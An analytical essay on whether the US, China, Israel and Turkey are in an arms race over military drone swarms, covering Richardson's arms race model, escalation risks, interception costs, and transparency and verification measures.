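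One fearful country isn't enough to cause a runaway race. If A reacts at 1.2 and B at 0.5, *kl* is 0.6 and their arms level off at 55 and 37.5. But adding a third country can make a stable pair unstable. Suppose three countries each react at 0.6 to each of the others. Any two alone would level off at 25 each, but with all three, each country's combined reaction is 1.2 and their arms grow without limit.

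Delay can also prevent the arms from settling. Faria and Martynyuk add a time lag to the model for gathering intelligence, debating budgets and building factories. By their formula, the pair that would settle at 20 will still do so if the lag is shorter than about 1.05 years. With a longer lag, their arms can swing above and below 20 by ever larger amounts. This limit is a third of the one in an earlier study, which they correct. The coefficients here are invented, so the figure doesn't apply to any real budget, but the result suggests that slow procurement won't necessarily calm a rivalry.

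### What the model leaves out

Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments do sometimes stop to think, and they can run out of money. The model has no budget limit, so countries in a runaway race keep building up their arms forever. Smith points out that even the fatigue term could mean several things, including exhaustion, bureaucratic inertia and the speed at which a country moves towards a target it has set itself.

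The model also doesn't specify what x and y measure. This is a serious problem for swarms, because no obvious unit covers both a thousand more drones and better software for the existing ones. The software is also hard for a rival to assess. Scharre said in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that states can count each other's aircraft and tanks but can't easily tell whose swarming algorithm is better. They may therefore respond to television footage or to the worst case they can imagine.

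Smith reports limited evidence that real spending by any two countries follows the equations for long. India and Pakistan fitted them better than most pairs from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

Even a good fit wouldn't prove that two countries were reacting to each other. Each might be arming under pressure from its own weapons industry, or both might be responding to a third country. For swarms, the obvious outside influence is the war in Ukraine.

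### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the classic account in 1978. A security dilemma requires neither aggressive intentions nor fast growth in spending, so the term covers many more cases than "arms race" does.

In the Taiwan Strait, for example, the Pentagon wants cheap drones that could stop a Chinese invasion fleet. Chinese planners could see the same drones as a threat to ports and air defences on the mainland, and build more swarms to destroy the US drones before they take off. US commanders would then have more reason to worry about their bases. But making a rival less safe isn't always a mistake. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who points out that it can deter an attack. It becomes a mistake when the rival's response leaves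 the first state no safer than before, or less safe.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, describes two versions of the dilemma. Suppose a state values the possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 3 | 4 |
| It arms, the other doesn't | 4 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| The other arms, it doesn't | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. In the stag hunt, a state prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too, which with these payoffs means thinking the chance is above 50%. Two states in a stag hunt may arm out of distrust, even though neither wants to exploit the other.

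That distrust is harder to overcome when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. A state that builds fixed forts becomes safer without threatening to invade anyone, and its neighbours can see this. If a state instead buys weapons that are equally useful for attack, its neighbours can't tell whether it is peaceful, and a peaceful state loses an easy way to reassure them.

A rival can infer something about a drone's purpose from its range. The American drones that flew 15 kilometres in the Pentagon's second Gauntlet contest couldn't cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. If they were based on Taiwan, they would mainly threaten troops trying to land. Turkey's neighbours can't take the same reassurance from the K2, which has a claimed range of more than 2,000 kilometres. But a ship or a larger drone can carry short-range drones towards their targets,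 and software that finds landing craft could be retrained to find radars. Swarms are therefore among the harder weapons to classify as offensive or defensive.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that the dilemma does not always get worse as attacking becomes easier, although scholars usually expect it to. They model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts towards offence, their welfare falls at first but then rises again. If this is right, a technology that gives attackers a modest advantage could be worse for everyone than one that gives them a large advantage.

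### Scharre's case against calling it a race

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race" does. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. Scharre accepts that the United States and China may well be the sort of rivals Wallace meant, so the case against the label rests mainly on spending. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget. In October 2025 Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition" that will be won by whichever military learns to use AI best.

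The point about electricity is less persuasive for swarms than for AI in general. Twenty drones with warheads are plainly weapons, even if some of their software also has civilian uses.

Whether swarm spending is still small depends on what we include. For 2027 the Pentagon plans to spend more than $70 billion on drones, defences against them and some related weapons. That is about 5 per cent of the $1.45 trillion that the Senate's spending bill and Trump's proposed $350 billion package would together provide. Collaborative autonomy, the budget line closest to swarming, accounts for about 0.3 per cent.

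The rate of growth is stronger evidence of an arms race. The plan for 2027 is more than four times the request for 2026, though it covers a somewhat wider set of weapons. Wallace's highest figure was 25 per cent a year. But most of the increase depends on money Congress hasn't approved, and growth from a small base is often fast. Wallace's 10 per cent threshold is also for total military spending. The $350 billion package could push growth in that total past the threshold, but swarms would account for very little of it.

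Scharre's focus on the share of the budget could miss a rapid build-up, because attritable drones are supposed to be cheap. The $5 billion that the Pentagon spent on AI in 2020 would buy about 1.7 million small attack drones at $3,000 each. That would be an extraordinary build-up for less than 1 per cent of the budget.

We can't run the same test on China, which publishes no budget for swarms. The market estimate that Ditter cites would mean growth of about 29 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, but it is based on the assumption that Chinese spending is similar to US spending, so we can't use it to settle the question.

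Scharre's argument still holds for military AI as a whole, but it is much weaker for drones in 2026 than it was in 2021, at least for the United States.

### The case that a race is under way

Bill Edwards, a retired US officer, writes in *The New Arms Race* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that "we are once again in an arms race." He thinks countries are competing for dominance in uncrewed systems and that the United States is behind in small tactical drones. He points to China's enormous drone industry, Turkey's exports and Israel's combat experience.

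Edwards's best evidence comes from Ukraine, where brigades design and build their own drones and improve them about every three months. By a Ukrainian estimate, it now takes seven drones to destroy a modern tank, up from three. Russia evidently responded by protecting its tanks better, and Ukraine by sending more drones. But the article doesn't show the United States, China, Israel or Turkey responding to each other in this way. Edwards, who directs counter-drone operations at the US company ENSCO, recommends that the Pentagon invest more in counter-drone technology.

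*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes arms race dynamics in military AI as "already observable". It argues that smaller wars speed up the competition by letting states test new weapons and see which work, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn. This is plausible, but learning from other wars would also lead states to buy similar drones without feeling threatened by each other. Dasdan's example of competitive escalation is Russia and Ukraine, which both rapidly increased drone production and use while governments were discussing limits on such weapons. The clearest drone race is therefore between two countries already at war, and neither is among the four covered here.

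### The United States and China

If the two countries are racing, some of their decisions should follow from what the other has done. The main dated steps, with the reasons people gave for them, are:

| Date | Step | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | China's CETC flies 119 drones, eight months after the US flight of 103 | Unclear |
| 2021 | Chinese military researchers call for faster work on swarms | US advances |
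| August 2023 | The Pentagon announces Replicator | China's ability to outbuild the United States |
| January 2026 | Chinese television shows one soldier controlling a swarm; the Pentagon opens its Orchestrator contest | Unclear |
| March 2026 | Chinese television shows Atlas; PLA Daily predicts AI-driven swarms | Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East |
| September 2026 | The Pentagon announces an Autonomous Warfare Command | Partly Ukraine's drone service, according to Senate staff |

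The steps of 2021 and 2023 are the best evidence of a race, because people on each side cited the threat from the other. This fits Ditter's finding that fear of US advances was one of China's motives. Both sides had reason to exaggerate the threat to win funding, but it would be odd if neither believed in it.

Timing alone is much weaker evidence. The two events of January 2026 were so close together that neither is likely to have caused the other. CETC's 2017 record looks like a response to the American flight, but the company may already have been planning it.

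China also kept working towards Atlas when LOCUST and other American programmes stalled. If it had been responding mainly to American swarms, we might have expected it to slow down. But it may have continued because Chinese researchers overestimated the Americans, as the writings of 2021 suggest, or because orders had already been placed.

I think Taiwan is the better explanation, since the PLA would need to get past Taiwanese and American air defences even if the United States had no swarms.

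The United States and China could be in an arms race without building the same weapons. Smith gives the example of castles and siege equipment. China is developing swarms to exhaust air defences, while the US Army plans to buy thousands of Coyote interceptors. The Pentagon wants drones that could stop an invasion fleet, and PLA authors are calling for layered defences against swarms. These plans fit together well enough to suggest that each side is preparing for the other, though the Middle East is also a major reason for the Army's interest in Coyotes.

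### Israel and Turkey

Israel's programme can be explained without reference to China, Turkey or the United States. The army wanted to find hidden rocket launchers and to fight with fewer soldiers. Israel's contest with Hezbollah doesn't meet Wallace's definition of an arms race, because Hezbollah is not a state and its forces are not comparable to Israel's. The two sides do react to each other, however. For example, Israeli troops hung up nets against Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones.

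Iran is a more plausible rival for Israel. They fought in June 2025 and again in March 2026, but there is no sign that Israel developed its swarms in response to Iran's drones. A race between them would mainly involve missiles, drones and air defences. Foreign sales probably matter less to Israel's swarm work, because drones are a small part of its arms exports.

Exports are a much bigger factor in Turkey, where Baykar depends on foreign buyers. Baykar's K2 drone resembles the cheap long-range drones that Russia fires at Ukraine, so Turkish designers may well have learned from that war, though Baykar hasn't said so in its announcements.

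Turkey and Israel could enter an arms race with each other if their relations keep getting worse, but so far there is no public evidence that either has changed its swarm programme because of the other's. Israel began its work with a different enemy in mind, and only Turkey's long-range drones, not the Kargu, could reach Israel from Turkish territory.

### Parallel modernisation

All four states might have built swarms at about the same time without racing each other. Processors, cameras and radios have become cheap, and every general staff can watch the war in Ukraine. If these two factors are the whole explanation, plans should change when prices fall or when something works in Ukraine. In a race, plans should also change when a rival does something new.

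The United States and China seem to be responding partly to each other and partly to the war in Ukraine. The Pentagon hurried Replicator because of China, but the war in Ukraine influenced what it chose to buy. Chinese writers have cited American advances in some years and the war in Ukraine in others.

Parallel modernisation is enough to explain the swarm programmes of the other pairs of countries. The United States and Turkey are NATO allies, and the US Army is buying drones from Israel's Elbit. China has no direct military rivalry with Israel or Turkey that would explain a race in swarms. Israel and Turkey are increasingly hostile but have not visibly responded to each other's swarms.

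That leaves the United States and China. They are already in an arms race by Smith's definition, because a lasting rivalry is leading both to acquire drones and defences against them. The case is unproven by Wallace's stricter definition, because most of the American increase was still a request in early December 2026 and China publishes no figures showing how fast it is building up.

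## How could this competition cause a war or make one worse?

A race to build swarms would waste money even if nobody launched them, but it would be far more serious if it made war between the United States and China more likely or harder to stop. No known war has begun with a swarm, so arguments about this risk rely on comparisons with nuclear weapons, stock markets and single drones.

Altmann and Sauer (2017) made an early and detailed case for worry in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Two years later, the US political scientist Michael Horowitz focused on the speed of autonomous weapons and the reduced human control over them, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*.

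### Striking first with hidden drones

Crisis stability is greater when each side has less to gain by striking first. Suppose a state expects to lose 50 units if its rival strikes first, 40 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if there is peace. It should wait unless it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 80 per cent. If hidden drones could destroy many of the rival's aircraft on the ground, striking first might reduce the state's losses to 20, and the threshold would fall to 40 per cent. Each government would also know that the other had the same reason to strike first, which would make both more nervous.

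Altmann and Sauer think swarms strengthen the temptation to strike first because they put no soldiers at risk, cost little and can attack from many directions at once. Small drones carry little explosive, but they could damage the antennas, sensors or air intakes that nuclear forces depend on. Even if such an attack had little chance of disarming a nuclear power, the possibility of one could increase distrust.

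The best evidence is Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's surprise drone attack on Russian bomber bases. *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (2025) asks what would prevent China from attacking US air bases in the same way, or Pakistan from attacking Indian ones. The operation shows that a surprise drone attack can work, but because Russia and Ukraine were already at war, it doesn't show that being able to launch one would lead a government to start a war.

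Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives good reasons to doubt that an attacker could destroy a rival's nuclear forces. To destroy mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to find all of them at the same time, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved. Submarines are even harder to track. This argument is much weaker for air bases, which can't move, although a defender can shelter or disperse its aircraft.

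### Decisions at machine speed

Horowitz warned, in remarks summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. A government that fears a sudden defeat might let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Either step would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

There have been several false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming US missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. Altmann and Sauer point out that during the Cold War people usually had at least 10 minutes to check a warning, because missiles took that long to arrive. Software that had to respond within a second would leave no time for a person to check.

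Horowitz replies that faster detection could give leaders more time to think, and that leaders have strong reasons to keep control over escalation. Governments already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war. He finds too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability.

Long-range drones are also slow. At 200 km/h, a drone would take 39 minutes to cross the narrowest part of the Taiwan Strait, longer than many nuclear missiles need to reach their targets. But a drone launched from a truck 5 kilometres away could arrive in under two minutes. The pressure to automate is therefore greatest in local defence, where software could open fire before a government has decided whether it is at war.

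### When two swarms meet

Altmann and Sauer fear that an accidental exchange of fire between swarms could escalate before anyone understood what had happened. For example, American and Chinese swarms might be patrolling close to each other during a crisis when one misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket launch and scatters. The other might then classify the sudden movement as the start of an attack and fire. Neither side could properly test for this interaction beforehand, because neither would have the other's software.

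Commerce provides some of the best evidence that automated systems can escalate when they react to each other. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs raised prices in response to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. This can happen even when each program follows a reasonable rule. If one seller always charges 25 per cent more than the other, who always matches the new price, a $100 book passes $23.7 million after 56 rounds. In the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, automatic trading helped drive down share prices until safeguards suspended the trading.

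No authority can switch off two countries' swarms the way a stock exchange can stop trading for everyone. However, programmers can limit what their own country's drones do, for example by forbidding them to pursue an opponent or fire outside a small area. A clash between drones need not become a war, because political leaders would still have to decide whether to send more forces. Altmann and Sauer accept that their escalation argument doesn't apply where one side has no such weapons. It therefore fits the United States and China much better than Israel's fighting in Gaza.

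### Pressure to cut testing short

Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that competition can push developers to deploy AI systems before testing them adequately. Armed forces might also remove human checks to keep pace. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said the Pentagon would not delegate lethal decisions to machines except where events moved faster than people could react. But he acknowledged that the Pentagon might have to reconsider if a rival was willing to delegate more.

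Rare faults are easy to miss in a short test programme. Suppose a fault makes a drone attack the wrong target once in every 1,000 flights. Engineers who fly 300 tests have a 74 per cent chance of never seeing it. If they fly 3,000, the chance falls to 5 per cent. An army that then flies 30,000 missions should expect about 30 attacks on the wrong target.

Horowitz replies that "militaries want their systems to work", and that the US military has been slower to adopt AI because it is hard to validate. The white pickups in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge contest give some support to both sides, because they show that target recognition can fail badly and that a realistic test can expose the fault. There is no public evidence that any of the four states has fielded an unsafe swarm because a rival was ahead.

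Commanders may trust new software too much. Horowitz expects people to overestimate a new technology at first, when they are less likely to look for errors. Later, they may distrust it even after it has become reliable. The early period is more worrying because it could coincide with a rush to buy swarms.

### Spread to other states and armed groups

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons will spread more easily than nuclear ones because civilian companies make many of the parts and anyone who obtains the software can copy it. A state or armed group that doesn't care about hitting civilians can also accept much cruder target recognition.

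Simple drones have spread. About 100 countries now have military drones, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, but those reports came after the growth in attacks.

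Kempkey and colleagues say that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has moved between conflicts so far. The cartel figures are therefore poor evidence that swarms are spreading, and an armed group can do great harm without one. Swarms could still add to the risk of war between states if an armed group used one and the victim blamed the group's foreign backer.

### What it costs to stop a drone

The offence–defence balance describes whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with current weapons. Drones are often said to favour attackers because they cost less than the missiles that shoot them down. But Calcara, Gilli and colleagues argue in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most studies of new technologies have assumed an advantage for attackers rather than tested for one.

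Suppose 100 Shahed-type drones attack a base. They cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, or $2 million to $5 million in total. The defender fires one interceptor at each drone, then another at each survivor, and every shot has an 80 per cent chance of success. On average, the defender uses 120 interceptors and four drones get through.

| Interceptor | Rough price each | Cost of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $480 million |
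| Coyote Block 2 | $125,000 | $15 million |
| Small interceptor drone (assumed price) | $5,000 | $0.6 million |

A defender using Patriots spends about 100 to 240 times as much as the attacker, and one using Coyotes spends 3 to 7.5 times as much. A defender using small interceptor drones spends less than the attacker. Even if each interceptor drone hit only half the time, five rounds of firing would use about 194 of them, cost just under $1 million and let about three attacking drones through. But the defender would need enough warning to fire five times, and a cheap interceptor might be too slow to catch a faster drone.

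Raytheon reports that its Coyote interceptor made 600 intercepts in the 2026 war with Iran, which suggests a similar cost exchange. If each intercept took one Coyote and every target was a Shahed, the interceptors cost $75 million and Iran lost drones worth $12 million to $30 million.

Firing can be the right choice even when the defender spends more than the attacker. If each drone would have done $1 million of damage, the $15 million spent on Coyotes prevented $96 million in damage. Running out of interceptors is a more serious problem. The US Army's planned 6,700 Coyotes would be enough for about 55 attacks of this size.

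Lasers and microwave weapons use electricity instead of missiles, so each shot costs very little, although the weapon itself is expensive. Lasers are limited more by time than by money. A laser that has a range of 3 kilometres and needs five seconds per drone can stop 12 drones flying at 50 metres a second before they arrive. Stopping 100 that arrived together would take nine lasers, and fog or rain would weaken the beams. A microwave weapon can disable several drones at once, so it is better suited to swarms. But at its claimed range, China's Hurricane 3000 would also have only about a minute to disable drones flying at that speed, and designers can shield a drone's electronics.

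### How the balance could shift as swarms grow

Even if the price and quality of drones stayed the same, the balance between attack and defence could change as both sides bought more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growth may help attackers at first, when they can concentrate on gaps in the defence, and defenders later, when they may be able to fill every gap.

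In a simple version of their invasion model, a base has ten approaches, each with room for 20 drones from either side. Each defender stops one attacker. The defenders spread out evenly and can't switch approaches in time, while the attackers crowd into as few approaches as possible.

| Drones on each side | Attackers that get through |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 |
| 40 | 32 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 160 | 32 |
| 200 | 0 |

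With 100 drones a side, the defenders put ten on each of ten approaches. The attackers send 20 down each of five approaches, and half of them get through. With 200 a side, the defenders can fill every approach with 20 drones, and no attackers get through.

Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect this reversal with missiles. If A missiles face D interceptors, each with a chance P of hitting its target, the expected number that get past is A(1 − P)^(D/A). With one interceptor per missile and an 80 per cent chance of success, an average of 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. Doubling the number of both missiles and interceptors therefore doubles the expected damage. Interceptor missiles can't form a complete wall because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones, however, could hover, coordinate and perhaps attack several targets in turn.

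Garfinkel and Dafoe call a later shift towards defence plausible "but far from certain". The shift depends on defenders using swarms of their own, and matters less if they rely mostly on guns or microwave weapons. Even if it happens, a race could first pass through a dangerous period in which each new purchase helps attackers more than defenders.

### Would swarms help Taiwan?

Whether drones favour attack or defence also depends on what each side is trying to do. An attacker may easily damage an air base with drones yet be unable to conquer an island. A Chinese invasion fleet travelling at 37 km/h would take about three and a half hours to cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest. Its ships would be large and exposed, while Taiwan could hide its drones on land. A thousand drones at $100,000 each would cost $100 million, which could be good value if they sank even a few big ships.

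The best argument that swarms could help to prevent a war is that a large stock of short-range drones makes everyone safer, because it can stop a landing on Taiwan but can't conquer China. War on the Rocks carries a broader version of this argument, which holds that weakness causes wars and that too much caution about arming would tempt Beijing to try to seize Taiwan quickly.

But China could use its own swarms to exhaust Taiwan's air defences and then attack Taiwan's drone storage sites. It could also blockade the island from beyond the range of Taiwan's drones. The argument that drones favour the defender is therefore much stronger for a landing than for a blockade, and it depends on the drones surviving the first attack. Taiwan could improve their chances by spreading them across many hidden sites. If it kept them in a few warehouses, China would have more reason to strike early.

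### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone worth $130 million. Tensions were already high, but the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than air strikes. The World (2022) attributes this restraint largely to the drone having no crew on board. President Trump said that a pilot would have made a big difference.

Russia's behaviour in 2015 suggests the same thing. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone that October, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

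Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this idea in seven games with 28 people who had military experience. Teams of three to five had 30 minutes to plan a US response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a crewed plane, in which all four people on board died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, and the players on one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three of the other teams recommended strikes.

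Seven games is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were the same three that had lost a crew. The games alone can't separate the effect of losing a crewed plane from the effect of losing four people. A survey of 158 US military officers separated them by varying whether the crewed plane's pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot had been rescued.

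These findings cover only how American officers responded to the loss of a single aircraft in an imaginary crisis. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response. The results also concern the side that loses a drone, not the side that a drone attacks. If a swarm killed 50 people at an air base, the side attacked would have little reason for restraint.

Drones may also make confrontations more common. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft, and he told MIT News that leaders now use force in more situations because doing so risks fewer lives and less political damage. If drones tripled the number of incidents but made each one only a quarter as likely to escalate, the total risk of escalation would fall by 25 per cent. If they instead caused five times as many incidents, with the same reduction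 in the chance of escalation, the total risk would rise by 25 per cent. No one has reliable figures for either effect.

### Do arms races lead to wars?

Most statistical studies find that disputes are more likely to become wars when the countries involved are in an arms race. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, found a strong link in serious disputes between major powers. Critics objected to his measure of arms races and his choice of disputes. In 1983 Paul Diehl changed both and found that 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race led to war, compared with 9 of 73 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

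In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Susan Sample compared competing measures of arms races and found a significant link to war with each one. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race led to war (26 per cent), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8 per cent). About three-quarters of the disputes with an arms race did not end in war.

Studies that begin with disputes leave out any arms race that deterred states from starting a dispute. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) therefore looked for arms races between long-term rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

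It is much harder to show that the arms caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) finds that arms races are most likely where stakes and uncertainty are already high, as in quarrels over territory. Those quarrels might lead to war even without an arms race.

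Suppose there are 100 bitter disputes, of which 25 per cent become wars, and 100 mild ones, of which 5 per cent do. Arms races accompany 80 of the bitter disputes and 20 of the mild ones but have no effect on the outcome. We would see wars in 21 per cent of the disputes with an arms race and 9 per cent of those without. A researcher who couldn't measure bitterness would wrongly conclude that the arms races caused the difference.

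The War on the Rocks article overstates the opposite case when it says that every war after an arms build-up resulted from the victim's weakness. After a war, a writer can usually find some weakness in the losing side. A fair test would also have to count the weak states that nobody attacked.

The studies are even less informative about swarms. Researchers have mostly measured arms races by total military spending, and swarms account for a tiny part of that. The territorial dispute over Taiwan could also produce both an arms race and a war, so a war there after a build-up of swarms wouldn't prove that the swarms caused it.

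## Could transparency or agreed rules slow the competition?

Openness and agreed rules could make an accidental clash between swarms less dangerous, but they probably won't stop the United States and China from building more drones. The most promising measures cover things that both sides can see, such as a large exercise or a swarm's distance from a ship. A rule that a person must approve each strike would be much harder to enforce, because outsiders can't see whether a drone's software waits for approval. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but left open whether those rules will be binding.

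### When openness helps, and when it backfires

Governments react to what they think a rival has. In Richardson's model, two countries that react moderately to each other (*k* = *l* = 0.5) settle at 20 units of arms each. If each overestimated the other's arms by 50 per cent, they would settle at 40, and if each thought the other had twice as much as it did, their arms would never stop growing. An accurate count that both sides trusted would bring them back to 20.

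The same count could also intensify the competition. If each country had been underestimating the other by half, both would have settled at about 13, and both would rise to 20 after learning the truth.

Openness can also show that a rival is holding back. If the competition is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too, evidence that a rival has not expanded its drone factories could give a state the confidence to hold back. That evidence wouldn't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would gain by building more drones even if it were certain that the other would not.

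Some disclosures help an enemy. The Pentagon's openness about the white pickups in Swarm Forge informed the public, but opponents could also learn from it that a few old pickups might make good decoys. Armed forces therefore have a legitimate reason to hide some of the test results that outsiders would most like to see.

### Chinese television and American budgets

China's television footage of Atlas gives no failure rate or production figures. A country with only one good launcher and six good drones could have made the same film as a country with a reliable 96-drone swarm. The film therefore gives American planners little reason to lower their estimates, and cautious planners may assume the worst. Their caution may suit China if it wants to deter the United States, but it works against China if the Pentagon responds by buying more interceptors and drones.

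US budget documents are more informative than publicity films because Congress and arms companies rely on them. They show, for example, that LOCUST's budget for realistic trials fell to $13,000. But published budgets can also alarm a rival. The Pentagon's 2027 request for DAWG, its autonomous warfare group, is almost 14 times what the group would probably get under the Senate's draft, so a Chinese planner who reacted to the request would be responding to money that may never arrive. The documents also contain little information about how well the drones work.

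China could do much to correct exaggerated fears by publishing how many Swarm-2 launch trucks the PLA has bought. But American planners would then know how many trucks they had to destroy, which is one reason to doubt that China will publish the number.

### Five practical measures

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make military activity easier for others to read. Five would suit drone swarms:

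| Measure | What a state discloses | Who could check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large swarm exercises | Date, area and number of drones | Neighbours with radar or satellites; invited observers | Observers may learn tactics |
| Published policy on human control | Who approves strikes, and what drones do when they lose contact | Legislators and journalists can check the rules, but not each strike | An enemy may learn when jamming works |
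| Shared test standards | Test methods, and perhaps scores | Independent laboratories or foreign buyers | Many test flights; scores may expose faults |
| Incident hotline | What happened and whether anyone ordered it | The other side, partly, from its own sensor records | Round-the-clock staff; admitting mistakes |
| Rules for drones that meet at sea or in the air | Minimum distances and warning signals | Both sides, from radar tracks and video | Less freedom to watch or follow a rival |

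Advance notice of exercises would be among the easiest measures to adopt. The United States and Turkey already take part in the Vienna Document, a European agreement under which states announce exercises of at least 9,000 troops 42 days ahead. Two Chinese launch trucks could put 96 drones in the air with a tiny fraction of that many troops, so a rule for swarms would have to count drones instead. It could, for example, require notice whenever more than 50 will fly together. China and Israel don't take part in the Vienna Document and would need a separate arrangement.

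A published policy can be precise enough to help an enemy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 specifies who has to review an autonomous weapon, which reveals little that an enemy could use. But if Turkey announced that its Kargu drones turn back when they lose contact, an enemy would know that jamming alone could stop them.

Work on test standards has begun. Brazil suggested a standard from the engineering association IEEE as a building block for confidence-building measures, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Turkey told the UN in 2025 that it would support work on standards for the responsible use of autonomous weapons. In a useful test, testers might jam the radios of 20 drones for two minutes, disable five of them, and count how often the rest proposed to attack a civilian vehicle. States could agree on the method and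 keep their scores secret. Exporters such as Elbit and STM might want to publish theirs, because foreign buyers otherwise have little but advertising to judge by.

A hotline would be too slow to stop two swarms from firing, but it could help persuade each government that the other hadn't ordered an attack. It works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

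### An agreement that worked

Rules for encounters have a good precedent. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, pointed their guns at each other and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other and banned mock attacks. Naval officers from both sides then met every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued even when relations were very bad.

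The agreement worked partly because captains could see violations from the bridge and neither navy had to give up any ships. Both navies also wanted to avoid collisions, so they gained from the rules without having to trust each other much.

A version for drones would need larger distances. Two drones flying towards each other at 50 metres a second would cover a gap of 500 metres in five seconds, leaving a supervisor little time to understand what is happening. A gap of 5 kilometres would give the supervisor 50 seconds. Programmers could build the minimum distance into the software, along with a rule that a swarm must turn away rather than pursue. The United States and China already have voluntary rules for meetings between their ships and aircraft, but those rules largely rely on a crew being able to answer a radio call.

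Such an agreement would reduce the danger from swarms on patrol, but it wouldn't limit how many each side builds or stop a deliberate surprise attack.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Suppose a treaty required a person to approve every strike, and inspectors came to check 20 attack drones. They would find the same cameras, processors and radios whether the software waited for approval or an engineer had changed one setting so that the drones could attack without it. The inspectors could study a copy of the software, but they couldn't be sure that the army would load the same copy in a war.

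Inspectors could check compliance by examining the drones' software, but Turkey has already objected to this. Before the CCW's expert group adopted its report in September 2026, the Turkish delegate put on record that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Arms companies have good commercial reasons to keep both secret, and armies that fear hackers have good reasons too. But without the code, an inspector has to judge the software by watching what the drones do.

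Inspecting a drone's hardware can sometimes prove that it is autonomous, but not that a person is in control. The captured Russian V2U drones had no equipment for an operator to control them, so nobody could have approved their attacks in flight. If a drone has a radio, an operator might use it to approve attacks, or it might only send video back.

States could keep sealed records of every approval and show them to investigators after a disputed strike. The records would have to be kept at the ground station, since a one-way drone destroys any it carries. A government could refuse to hand them over or forge them, though making forgeries consistent with radar tracks and video would take some effort. The expert group's final text offers little support for this idea. Brazil complained that the text had lost the references to traceability found in all earlier versions, according to the United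 Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

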